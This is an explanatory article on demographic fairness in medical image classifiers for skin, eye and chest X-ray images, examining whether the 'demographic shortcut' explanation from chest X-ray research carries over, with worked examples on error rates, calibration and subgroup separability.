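# Fairness across age, sex and race in AI for skin and eye images, and whether the shortcut explanation from chest X-rays carries over

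## How differences in accuracy between patient groups are measured

Medical image classifiers are programs that take an image of part of the body and output a diagnosis or the probability of one. Skin and eyes suit them well because a camera can photograph both. Dermatologists photograph moles and other lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that reduces surface glare, to produce dermoscopic images. Eye clinics take fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the back of the eye that show the retina, its vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

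Classifiers for skin and eye images often make more errors on some patient groups than on others, with differences by age, sex, skin tone or ethnicity. Chest X-ray classifiers do the same, which researchers attribute to a "demographic shortcut", meaning that the model infers the patient's demographic group and this influences the diagnosis. Whether that explanation also applies to skin and eye images depends a good deal on which errors one counts.

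The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* describes a model for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. When trained on severely imbalanced data, the model was 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned ones. These figures don't show whether the model missed disease in dark-skinned patients or raised false alarms. A useless model can also have high accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is over 99% accurate.

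### From a picture to a yes or no

A skin-lesion classifier takes a dermoscopic image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for a condition such as malignancy. A fundus classifier does the same for retinopathy or glaucoma. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold. Patients who score at or above it are referred for a biopsy or to an eye specialist, and the rest are not referred.

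Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should depend on the medical harm of each kind of error. For one model of ovarian tumours, clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a real cancer. Fairness research tends to be less careful. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the shortcut explanation from chest X-rays to skin and eyes. They chose the threshold that maximises F1, which combines the share of ill patients found with the share of flagged patients who are ill. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one with neither of the two properties they asked for. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*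 (2026), two versions of a chest X-ray model ranked patients identically but missed different shares of the ill, because one version's thresholds were set by F1 and the other's by the results of the worst-off group.

### Two groups and one threshold

In a made-up example, a clinic runs a skin-lesion classifier on 400 younger and 400 older patients. The classifier has only three possible scores, to keep the arithmetic simple.

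| Score | Younger, cancer | Younger, no cancer | Older, cancer | Older, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 180 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 160 | 240 | 240 | 160 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the clinic refers everyone who scores 0.5 or 0.9. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. Here it is 12.5% for younger patients (20 of 160 with cancer) and 4.2% for older ones (10 of 240). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags. It is 25% for younger patients (60 of 240) and 44% for older ones (70 of 160). Many papers instead report sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the FNR. Specificity is 1 minus the FPR. A subgroup gap is a difference between two groups in any of these measures. The FNR gap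 at this clinic is 8.3 percentage points, to the disadvantage of younger patients.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) is calculated without a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Each age group in the table has 160 × 240 = 38,400 pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. In each group, the patient with cancer scores higher in 29,700 pairs and ties in 7,000, so the AUC is 33,200 / 38,400, or 0.86. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it misses three times as large a share of cancers in younger patients as in older ones.

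The scores are also accurate as probabilities. In each age group, cancer is present in 10% of patients who score 0.1, half of those who score 0.5 and 90% of those who score 0.9, so the model is calibrated within groups. The FNR gap arises because cancer is more common among the older patients (60% against 40%). Older patients tend to score higher than younger ones, whether or not they have cancer, so a single threshold misses a smaller share of the cancers in the older group.

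Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a shared threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates when a label is much more common in some groups than in others. Their example is CheXpert, a Stanford collection of real chest X-rays, where the label "No Finding" (no disease visible) applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40.

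Models often show no significant difference in AUC between patient groups even when their false positive rates (FPR) differ. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups within single hospitals across 117 chest X-ray classifiers. AUC did not differ significantly in any of them. FPR differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at another, by a median of 6. On skin images and laser scans of the retina, the study found no significant AUC gap for any attribute, but both FPR and sensitivity differed between age bands in all 16 models.

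A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. For skin type, the test could detect only AUC differences above roughly 0.07. Sampling variation also produces a gap between the best and worst groups, even when a model works equally well for all of them. At the first hospital, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced a gap of 0.046.

### Which error does the harm

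When the label is a disease, a false negative is an ill patient whom the model has missed. When the label is "No Finding", a positive answer means "healthy", so a missed patient is a false positive. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the false positive rate (FPR) for "No Finding" and the false negative rate (FNR) for every disease label. They assume that the model is used for screening or triage, where delayed treatment does more harm than an unnecessary check. Their skin task was to predict "No Finding" and their eye task was to predict "Retinopathy", so they report FPR gaps for skin and FNR gaps for eyes.

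### What would count as fair

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, supplied two definitions that medical researchers have taken over. A model satisfies equalized odds if, once the true diagnosis is given, its decision no longer depends on the group:

Pr(flagged | ill, group A) = Pr(flagged | ill, group B)

Pr(flagged | not ill, group A) = Pr(flagged | not ill, group B)

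Equalized odds requires the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to each be the same across groups. Equal opportunity requires this of only one of the two rates. Hardt and colleagues defined it for people who merit a good outcome, such as borrowers who will repay, but medical studies usually apply it to the harmful error.

A model can satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* audited a pneumonia detector on 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia and the same number of each without it. The detector found 205 of the men and 200 of the women with the disease, a difference well within chance, so equal opportunity roughly holds. But it raised false alarms for 73 of the women and 55 of the men without the disease, so equalized odds does not hold.

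Both definitions depend only on the difference between groups. Under max-min fairness, also called minimax fairness, the fairer of two models is the one whose worst-off group does better, even if the difference between groups is larger. Suppose the invented clinic buys a new model that misses 16 of the 160 younger patients with cancer (10%) and 2 of the 240 older ones (0.8%). The FNR falls in both groups, but the gap widens from 8.3 to 9.2 percentage points, so the new model is fairer under max-min fairness and less fair under equal opportunity.

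In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared eleven training methods on ten real medical image datasets and noticed that some methods improved results for every subgroup while possibly widening the gap between subgroups. They suggest equality between groups for scarce goods such as intensive-care beds, and max-min fairness for diagnosis. That division makes sense, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.

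### Closing a gap by making everyone worse off

Now suppose the clinic retrains its original model to close the gap, and the new model misses 24 of the 160 younger patients with cancer and 36 of the 240 older ones. FNR is 15% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds exactly, but the clinic now misses 60 cancers, up from 30. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. The term also covers the milder case in which only the better-served group does worse.

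Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this unintended result to methods that maximise accuracy subject to equality, because changing the decisions the model was least sure of reduces accuracy least. In the invented table, the clinic could equalise FNR at 12.5% by sending home 40% of the older patients who score 0.5, of whom 20 have cancer and 20 do not. Accuracy would not change, because the 20 new misses would cancel out the 20 avoided false alarms. To equalise FNR at 4.2%, the clinic would have to refer two-thirds of the younger patients who score 0.1, which would catch about 13 more cancers but add 120 false alarms. A procedure that maximises accuracy would therefore send the older patients home, which does nothing for the younger patients whom equalising was meant to help.

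*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) tested three training methods that penalise unequal errors. As the penalty increased, the gaps between groups in sensitivity and specificity went to zero, but performance fell in every group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) found a similar effect in US census data. Setting separate thresholds for each group to achieve equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup. A report that a gap has closed therefore means little without each group's error rate before and after.

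### Why equal errors conflict with calibration

In the invented table, patients with cancer have an average score of 0.68 if they are younger and 0.78 if they are older. For patients without cancer, the averages are 0.22 and 0.33. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model can remove both differences and stay calibrated only if its predictions are perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups.

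Their theorem concerns average scores. For decisions at a threshold, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, gives an equation that holds for any yes-or-no test:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the prevalence and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. Fix PPV at 70% and FNR at 12.5% in both groups. FPR must then be 25% where 40% of patients have cancer, and 56% where 60% do. No training method can get round this, because it is arithmetic. (Equal PPV is a relative of calibration and not the same thing. The model in the table is calibrated in both groups, and its PPV is 70% for the young and 77% for the old.)

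A model can stay calibrated while one error rate is equalised between groups, but *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that this necessarily widens the gap in the other error rate. Its method also makes predictions worse for the better-served group, by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's average. Yang and colleagues found the same conflict with "No Finding" on chest X-rays, where models with smaller FPR gaps between age groups had larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85). So wherever a disease is more common in one group, as most are in older people, eliminating the gap in error rates involves a trade-off, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

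### Training sets, test sets and external tests

A classifier learns its scoring rule from a training set of labelled images. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to make its average error on those images as small as possible, without taking patient groups into account. A group that makes up a twentieth of the images has about a twentieth of the weight in that average, so the model can perform badly on that group with little increase in its average error.

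Developers then count errors on a test set kept out of training. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained on 70% of each dataset, used 15% to choose between versions of a model and tested on the last 15%. All images of one patient should stay in the same part, because a model trained on some of them may score better on the rest. This is difficult with skin datasets. Lotfinia and colleagues divided ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermoscopic images, by lesion, so images of two moles from one person could still end up in different parts.

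Even with a clean split, the test set reflects the same clinics, cameras and diagnostic habits as the training set. An external test uses images from a site or dataset that played no part in training ("out-of-distribution" in machine-learning papers, as opposed to "in-distribution"). Yang and colleagues trained one "No Finding" model on CheXpert. Its FPR gap between women and men was a negligible 0.1 percentage points on CheXpert test images, so a developer who ran only this internal test would have reported the model as fair. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the gap was 3.2 points because FPR rose by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 in men.

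### Age, sex and race are different kinds of attribute

Researchers group patients into age bands, and the choice of bands matters. For chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues compare patients aged 18 to 40 with patients aged 80 to 100, which leaves out everyone in between. Age also changes the tissue being imaged and the likelihood of disease. Zong and colleagues mention datasets on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, in which the older subgroups contain more cases.

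Sex is usually recorded as one of two values in the patient's record, and it has direct biological effects on some diseases. Yang and colleagues give breast cancer as a case where a model should not ignore it. Race is a social category, and its link with disease may run through factors such as income, so the link can change between countries or decades. Skin tone, which dermatologists grade on separate scales, is visible in the image and varies widely within any one race. A model that uses a patient's age may well be using sound medical information, but that is much harder to argue for race.

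## The shortcut explanation in chest X-ray research

The shortcut explanation grew out of two findings about chest X-rays that appeared within six months of each other.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on three public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH) and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often a model labelled an ill patient "No Finding". On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, often had even higher rates.

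The models also wrongly called healthy patients ill less often in these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models leaned towards calling these patients healthy, rather than just being noisier on them. The NIH collection was an exception, with ill men and ill patients over 80 most often called healthy. But its test set had only 37 "No Finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness its researchers are studying.

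The second finding was that models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do this and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. None of the patient features they tested came close to explaining this result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65.

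Together, the two findings suggest that models take a demographic shortcut, but neither study tested this.

### Five claims

The full explanation needs five claims, and any of them can fail even if the ones before it are true.

1. Error rates differ between patient groups.
2. The model's internal features contain enough information to predict a patient's group (encoding).
3. The model's diagnoses use that information.
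4. This use causes the difference in error rates.
5. Removing the information narrows the difference, also at hospitals that supplied no training data.

For example, a model could encode sex because breast tissue shows up on X-rays, but not use it to detect fluid around the lungs. Even if the model used age to detect an enlarged heart, the gap between young and old patients could still come from wrong labels.

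### 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test of the explanation. They used six collections of chest X-rays:

| Collection | Location | Images | Share with "No Finding" | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No such label | No |
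| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | No |

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. The tasks were "No Finding", effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

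One of the six methods was standard training. ReSample balances the groups in the training data, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the group on which the model currently performs worst. DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the model's features, and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate. CDANN is a variant of DANN that takes the diagnosis into account. The last method averages the model's weights during training and ignores groups.

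To measure how much demographic information the models encoded, Yang and colleagues froze each trained model's features and fitted a logistic regression probe to predict the patient's group from them. The probes could predict age, sex and race in models for all four tasks. The models' error rates also differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

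### Are the gaps real?

Within months of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' results, Bernhardt and colleagues objected that a shared threshold alone could produce much of the pattern, as it did at the invented skin clinic. When a group has more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, the model may be biased, or the disease may just be more common in one group. The racial gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found in FPR but not in AUC fit this explanation.

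Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that if a model misses a disease more often in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage. That is a fair reply about harm, but in making it they concede that the cause may not be a shortcut.

Wrong labels are a harder problem. Suppose doctors overlook a tenth of ill women, and a random split puts these women's X-rays, wrongly labelled healthy, into both the training and test sets. Correctly identifying these women as ill will then count as a false alarm on the test, and a model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes will look fine. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that one can't assume the test labels are correct while blaming the bias on incorrect training labels, because both come from the same source. Developers can correct for differences in prevalence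 by resampling or moving thresholds, but wrong labels need fresh annotation.

Some of the labels are certainly wrong. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and in CheXpert's own evaluation, the "No Finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 when compared with labels assigned by radiologists.

Yang and colleagues addressed the objection about composition by rebalancing their test set so that every combination of age and race was the same size and had the same disease prevalence. Some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "No Finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly, but significant gaps remained. Age differences between racial groups, for instance, are therefore unlikely to fully explain a racial gap.

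Rebalancing the test set doesn't remove the effect of prevalence in the training data. The false positive rate is calculated only from patients who lack the label, so at a fixed threshold it doesn't depend on how many other patients have the label. A model that has learned that young people are more often healthy will still score them as healthier, however well balanced the test set is. Rebalancing doesn't correct wrong labels either.

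Comparing a model with doctors who read the same X-rays avoids part of this problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images labeled by radiologists, CheXzero matched or beat three other radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its gaps between demographic groups were much larger than theirs. The sample is small. If it has the same mix of patients as the full CheXpert dataset, only about 36 of the images come from Black patients, and even fewer from Black patients with any one condition.

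The gaps in error rates seem to be real, but it is much less clear how much of them comes from the models and how much from prevalence and labels.

### What do the probes pick up?

Few dispute that models encode age, sex and race. A probe using CheXzero's features identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. The three radiologists who tried the same task were only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

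But models that have never been trained to diagnose anything also encode demographic information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, included DINOv2, a general-purpose image model with no special training on X-rays. Probes on its features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 and race with an AUC of 0.76. The information is in the image, and capable networks seem to encode it whether or not it is useful for diagnosis. Finding it in a diagnostic model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

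It's also unclear whether the probes respond to the patient's body. Hospital staff usually X-ray standing patients from behind, and use a portable machine to X-ray bedridden patients from the front. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, notes that the direction is closely tied to the patient's condition. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, a probe could partly predict race from the direction of the beam.

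Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reported that differences in how staff take and process X-rays influence how models recognise race, and that mitigating these differences reduces underdiagnosis bias. This suggests a hospital could narrow the gap in underdiagnosis by addressing those differences instead of trying to remove race from the model.

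Gichoya and colleagues had considered this and thought it unlikely to be the full explanation. Their models still recognised race when all the X-rays came from one machine or one hospital location. That rules out differences between machines, but staff can use the same machine with different settings and positions. Both views could be partly right, since the racial signal may have more than one source.

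### Do diagnoses use the encoding?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a patient's group without using it. Their case that models do use it rests on a correlation. Models that encoded a group more strongly also tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap (R) |
|---|---|---|
| "No Finding" | Age | 0.82 |
| "No Finding" | Sex and race | 0.81 |
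| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

When they trained models on 14 labels at once, the correlation was positive for every combination of label and attribute.

These correlations are strong, but the published R and P values imply that each one rests on roughly 25 to 35 points, far fewer than the 3,456 models. They also don't show that stronger encoding causes a wider gap. Some training settings may produce richer features in general, which could strengthen the encoding and widen the gap separately. A stricter test would deliberately change the encoding and measure the effect on the gap, which is the idea behind shortcut testing.

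Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether classifiers use patient characteristics. They froze six pretrained networks and trained linear classifiers on their features to detect ten findings in MIMIC-CXR images. Then they subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from an attribute, such as sex. They retrained the classifiers on what was left and measured how far the AUC fell. A large fall would mean that the classifiers had been using that attribute.

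Removing sex lowered AUC by less than 0.001, although the networks encoded sex better than any other attribute (AUC 0.942). Race was also well encoded (0.83), and removing it lowered AUC by 0.0015. Removing heart failure lowered AUC the most, by 0.018, although the networks encoded it less well (0.774). How far AUC fell depended on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding, which alone explained about half of the variation.

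The results for age differed from those for sex and race. The networks encoded age well, and removing it lowered performance by 0.012, the third-largest drop among 24 attributes. Kim and colleagues say this is because many of the ten findings become more common with age and the signs are visible on the X-ray.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that chest X-ray classifiers make much use of race, but it has limits. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used them. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes, and sex and race still mattered least. But all their networks were frozen, whereas Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to diagnose disease, which gives a model more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

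### Does use cause the gap?

Kim and colleagues then tested whether removing an attribute narrows the gap. Across the six networks, the difference in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.071. Removing race changed this to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no difference. In a separate test, removing age together with the two heart conditions did not change the gaps by age and sex on average.

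Askari and Golnari appear to have found the opposite on CheXpert. They used LEACE to erase the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract, and then compared underdiagnosis rates. With features from BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, the rate before erasure was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for patients aged 60 to 80. After erasure, the difference was 5.4 points. With features from RAD-DINO, a radiology model, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

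The change in the racial gap was less certain. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap hardly changed.

The two studies probably don't contradict each other, because they measured different gaps. For an attribute with two values, such as sex, linear removal takes away the average difference between the groups. This mostly moves all the scores in a group up or down together. The ranking of patients within the group, and therefore the group's AUC, barely changes, but the number of patients who cross a shared threshold does change. Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUC, which such a shift barely affects, while Askari and Golnari measured error rates at a threshold, which it affects directly.

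Askari and Golnari have fairly direct evidence that the use of age information causes part of an age gap. That doesn't make age a shortcut, because younger patients in CheXpert do have "No Finding" more often, and a calibrated model should take this into account. Erasing the age information lowered average AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, it also shifted errors onto patients over 80. Their underdiagnosis rate was 2.7 points below that of patients aged 60 to 80 before the erasure and 3.5 points above it afterward.

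Gaps can also come from shortcuts unrelated to who the patient is. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, so a model can find many patients with the condition by looking for the drain. These patients least need to be found, because they are already being treated. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert. The classifiers' AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients in the test set had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66.

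Suppose women at some hospital get drains later than men. A model that looks for drains would miss more cases in women, even if it had no information about sex. The researchers didn't test this, and in their data AUC was higher for women overall. But they couldn't use a correlation between encoding and gaps to distinguish such a case from a demographic shortcut.

### Repairs at home and elsewhere

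The methods for narrowing fairness gaps worked on MIMIC-CXR's own test images. Yang and colleagues found that standard training produced an FNR gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults for cardiomegaly. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with little change in AUC, and ReSample narrowed such gaps in some cases. Besides the worse calibration already mentioned, the fairer models had lower average precision and F1 for "No Finding" and effusion.

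DANN removes information about the patient's group, but GroupDRO only changes how much each group counts in training, and it closed the gap too. Closing the gap therefore doesn't show that encoding group information caused it, so these results give the shortcut explanation only limited support.

Yang and colleagues then tested the same models on the other five collections. Models with a high AUC on the Boston data generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. For effusion and age, the fairness gap in Boston correlated almost perfectly with the gap elsewhere (R = 0.98). For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive one below 0.5, so fairness in Boston was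 a decent guide for choosing a model to use elsewhere in only half of the cases.

To see where an external gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. If E₁ and E₂ are the error rates of two groups, then:

E₁(new) − E₂(new) = [E₁(home) − E₂(home)] + [E₁(new) − E₁(home)] − [E₂(new) − E₂(home)]

In words, the gap at the new hospital is the gap at home, plus the change in the first group's error rate, minus the change in the second group's. For the "No Finding" model that looked fair to women and men on CheXpert but not on MIMIC-CXR, that gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 percentage points, while the published FPR gap is 3.2. Rounding could only just explain the difference. (With a home gap of +0.1 the sum would be exact, so the minus sign may be a slip.)

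Either way, nearly all of the gap appeared in the move between hospitals. The formula shows only where the gap arose and doesn't explain why the move was harder on women. The two collections clearly differ in their patients or their labelling, since "No Finding" applies to 10% of images in one and 40% in the other.

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model that could be used by a developer who can test only on their own site's data. After excluding models with a clearly lower AUC than the best standard model, they compared each rule's choice with the model that was fairest at the new site, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the patient's group least led to smaller external fairness gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest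 external gaps on average.

This is the main evidence that removing group information helps at new hospitals. The P value for the better of the two low-encoding rules is about 10⁻⁹⁴. A rank test on 42 settings can't produce a P value that small, so the test presumably treated 1,000 random resamples of the data as separate observations. The result may well be right, but the P value greatly overstates the evidence for it.

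The evidence on race is also limited. CheXpert is the only one of the five external collections that records it, so race is included in only 8 of the 42 settings, all from one hospital. Choosing a model with little encoding also differs from removing the encoding from a given model. Models with little encoding might rely less on whatever is peculiar to the home hospital. Askari and Golnari changed the encoding itself but applied the erasure only to CheXpert, so their result doesn't show whether a repair made at one hospital holds at another.

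Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat low encoding as a goal. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new method with ReSample, GroupDRO, DANN and others on CheXpert, and scores them partly on how poorly a classifier can predict age, sex and ethnicity from their features. If Kim and colleagues are right that encoding these attributes is largely separate from using them, a method could do well on that measure without making diagnoses fairer. In MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on the study of 3,456 models, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients.

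## How easily age, sex and race can be read from an image

A model can use a patient's sex as a shortcut only if it can predict sex from the image. Models can do this almost perfectly with chest X-rays. If they can't do it with skin and eye images, the shortcut explanation can't apply to those images.

Researchers measure how easily a patient's group can be read from an image by training a network only to predict the group and testing it on new images. The network's AUC measures subgroup separability, which is a property of the images. A model trained for diagnosis can encode group information only if the images contain it, and can use that information only if it encodes it.

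### Why separability matters

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from a basic rule of probability. For an image x, a diagnosis y and patient groups a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The left side is the chance of the diagnosis given the image, which standard training tries to estimate. On the right, p(y | x, a) is the same chance for a patient known to belong to group a, and p(a | x) is the chance that a patient with this image belongs to group a. The model's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores suited to each group, and the weights depend on how clearly the image shows the group.

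If the patient's group can be read from the image with certainty, that group gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the image contains no information about the group, p(a | x) equals p(a), the group's share of all patients. Jones and Glocker (2025) explain in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that the model must then give every group the same weighted average.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. In each group, 100 patients have clear signs of a disease, of whom 90 are ill, and 200 have faint signs, of whom 110 are ill. Nobody else is ill. Doctors overlooked the disease in 30% of group B's ill patients, so the training data wrongly list those patients as healthy. A model that fits its training labels perfectly would give these scores:

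| Training labels | A, clear signs | A, faint signs | B, clear signs | B, faint signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Wrong in B, groups fully separable | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Wrong in B, groups not separable | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

For faint signs in group B, only 77 of the 110 ill patients still have the right label, and 77 / 200 is 0.39. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it learns from both and arrives at (110 + 77) / 400, or 0.47.

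With a threshold of 0.5, the separable model misses 110 of group B's 200 ill patients and none of group A's, so the FNR gap is 55 percentage points. The non-separable model misses 110 in each group. It harms twice as many patients, but its gap is zero, so someone comparing the groups would see no problem.

The blended error is easier to fix, though. A threshold of 0.45 would catch every ill patient in the non-separable case but would still miss 110 patients in the separable one. The blended error also depends on group size. If only a quarter of the patients belonged to group B, the blended score for faint signs would be 0.51 and the model would miss nobody, while a separable model would still miss 55% of group B's cases.

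Even if the group can be identified correctly from the image only 70% of the time, faint signs score just over 0.50 in group A and 0.43 in group B, and all the harm falls on B.

### Eleven measurements

Jones and colleagues measured separability on five public datasets. Two are the chest X-ray collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. HAM10000 contains dermoscopic images, Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary clinical photographs of skin, and PAPILA contains fundus photographs taken to assess glaucoma. For each pair of dataset and attribute, they trained ten networks to tell two groups apart and averaged the AUCs:

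| Dataset | Images | Groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (eye) | 420 | Men, women | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9,958 | Men, women | 0.723 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9,958 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.803 |
| PAPILA (eye) | 420 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.812 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 16,012 | Skin types I–III, IV–VI | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (X-ray) | 127,118 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.920 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | 183,207 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.930 |
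| CheXpert (X-ray) | 127,118 | White, non-white | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | 183,207 | White, non-white | 0.951 |
| CheXpert (X-ray) | 127,118 | Men, women | 0.980 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | 183,207 | Men, women | 0.986 |

All six X-ray pairs rank above all five skin and eye pairs. The ranking also follows dataset size almost exactly, so it may not mean that X-rays contain more demographic information. PAPILA covers only 210 patients, and 70% of its images went into training, so the networks had about 294 photographs to learn the difference between men's and women's eyes. A low AUC may mean that the information is missing from the image or that the network had too few examples to learn to detect it.

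Separability also varies within radiology. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from mammograms with an AUC of 0.81, well below their results for chest X-rays.

### Deliberately wrong labels

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group of each training set as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any pair with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose, while accuracy in the other group mostly did not fall. The exception was sex on MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy fell in both groups. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a separate rule for each sex and so had less data for each rule.

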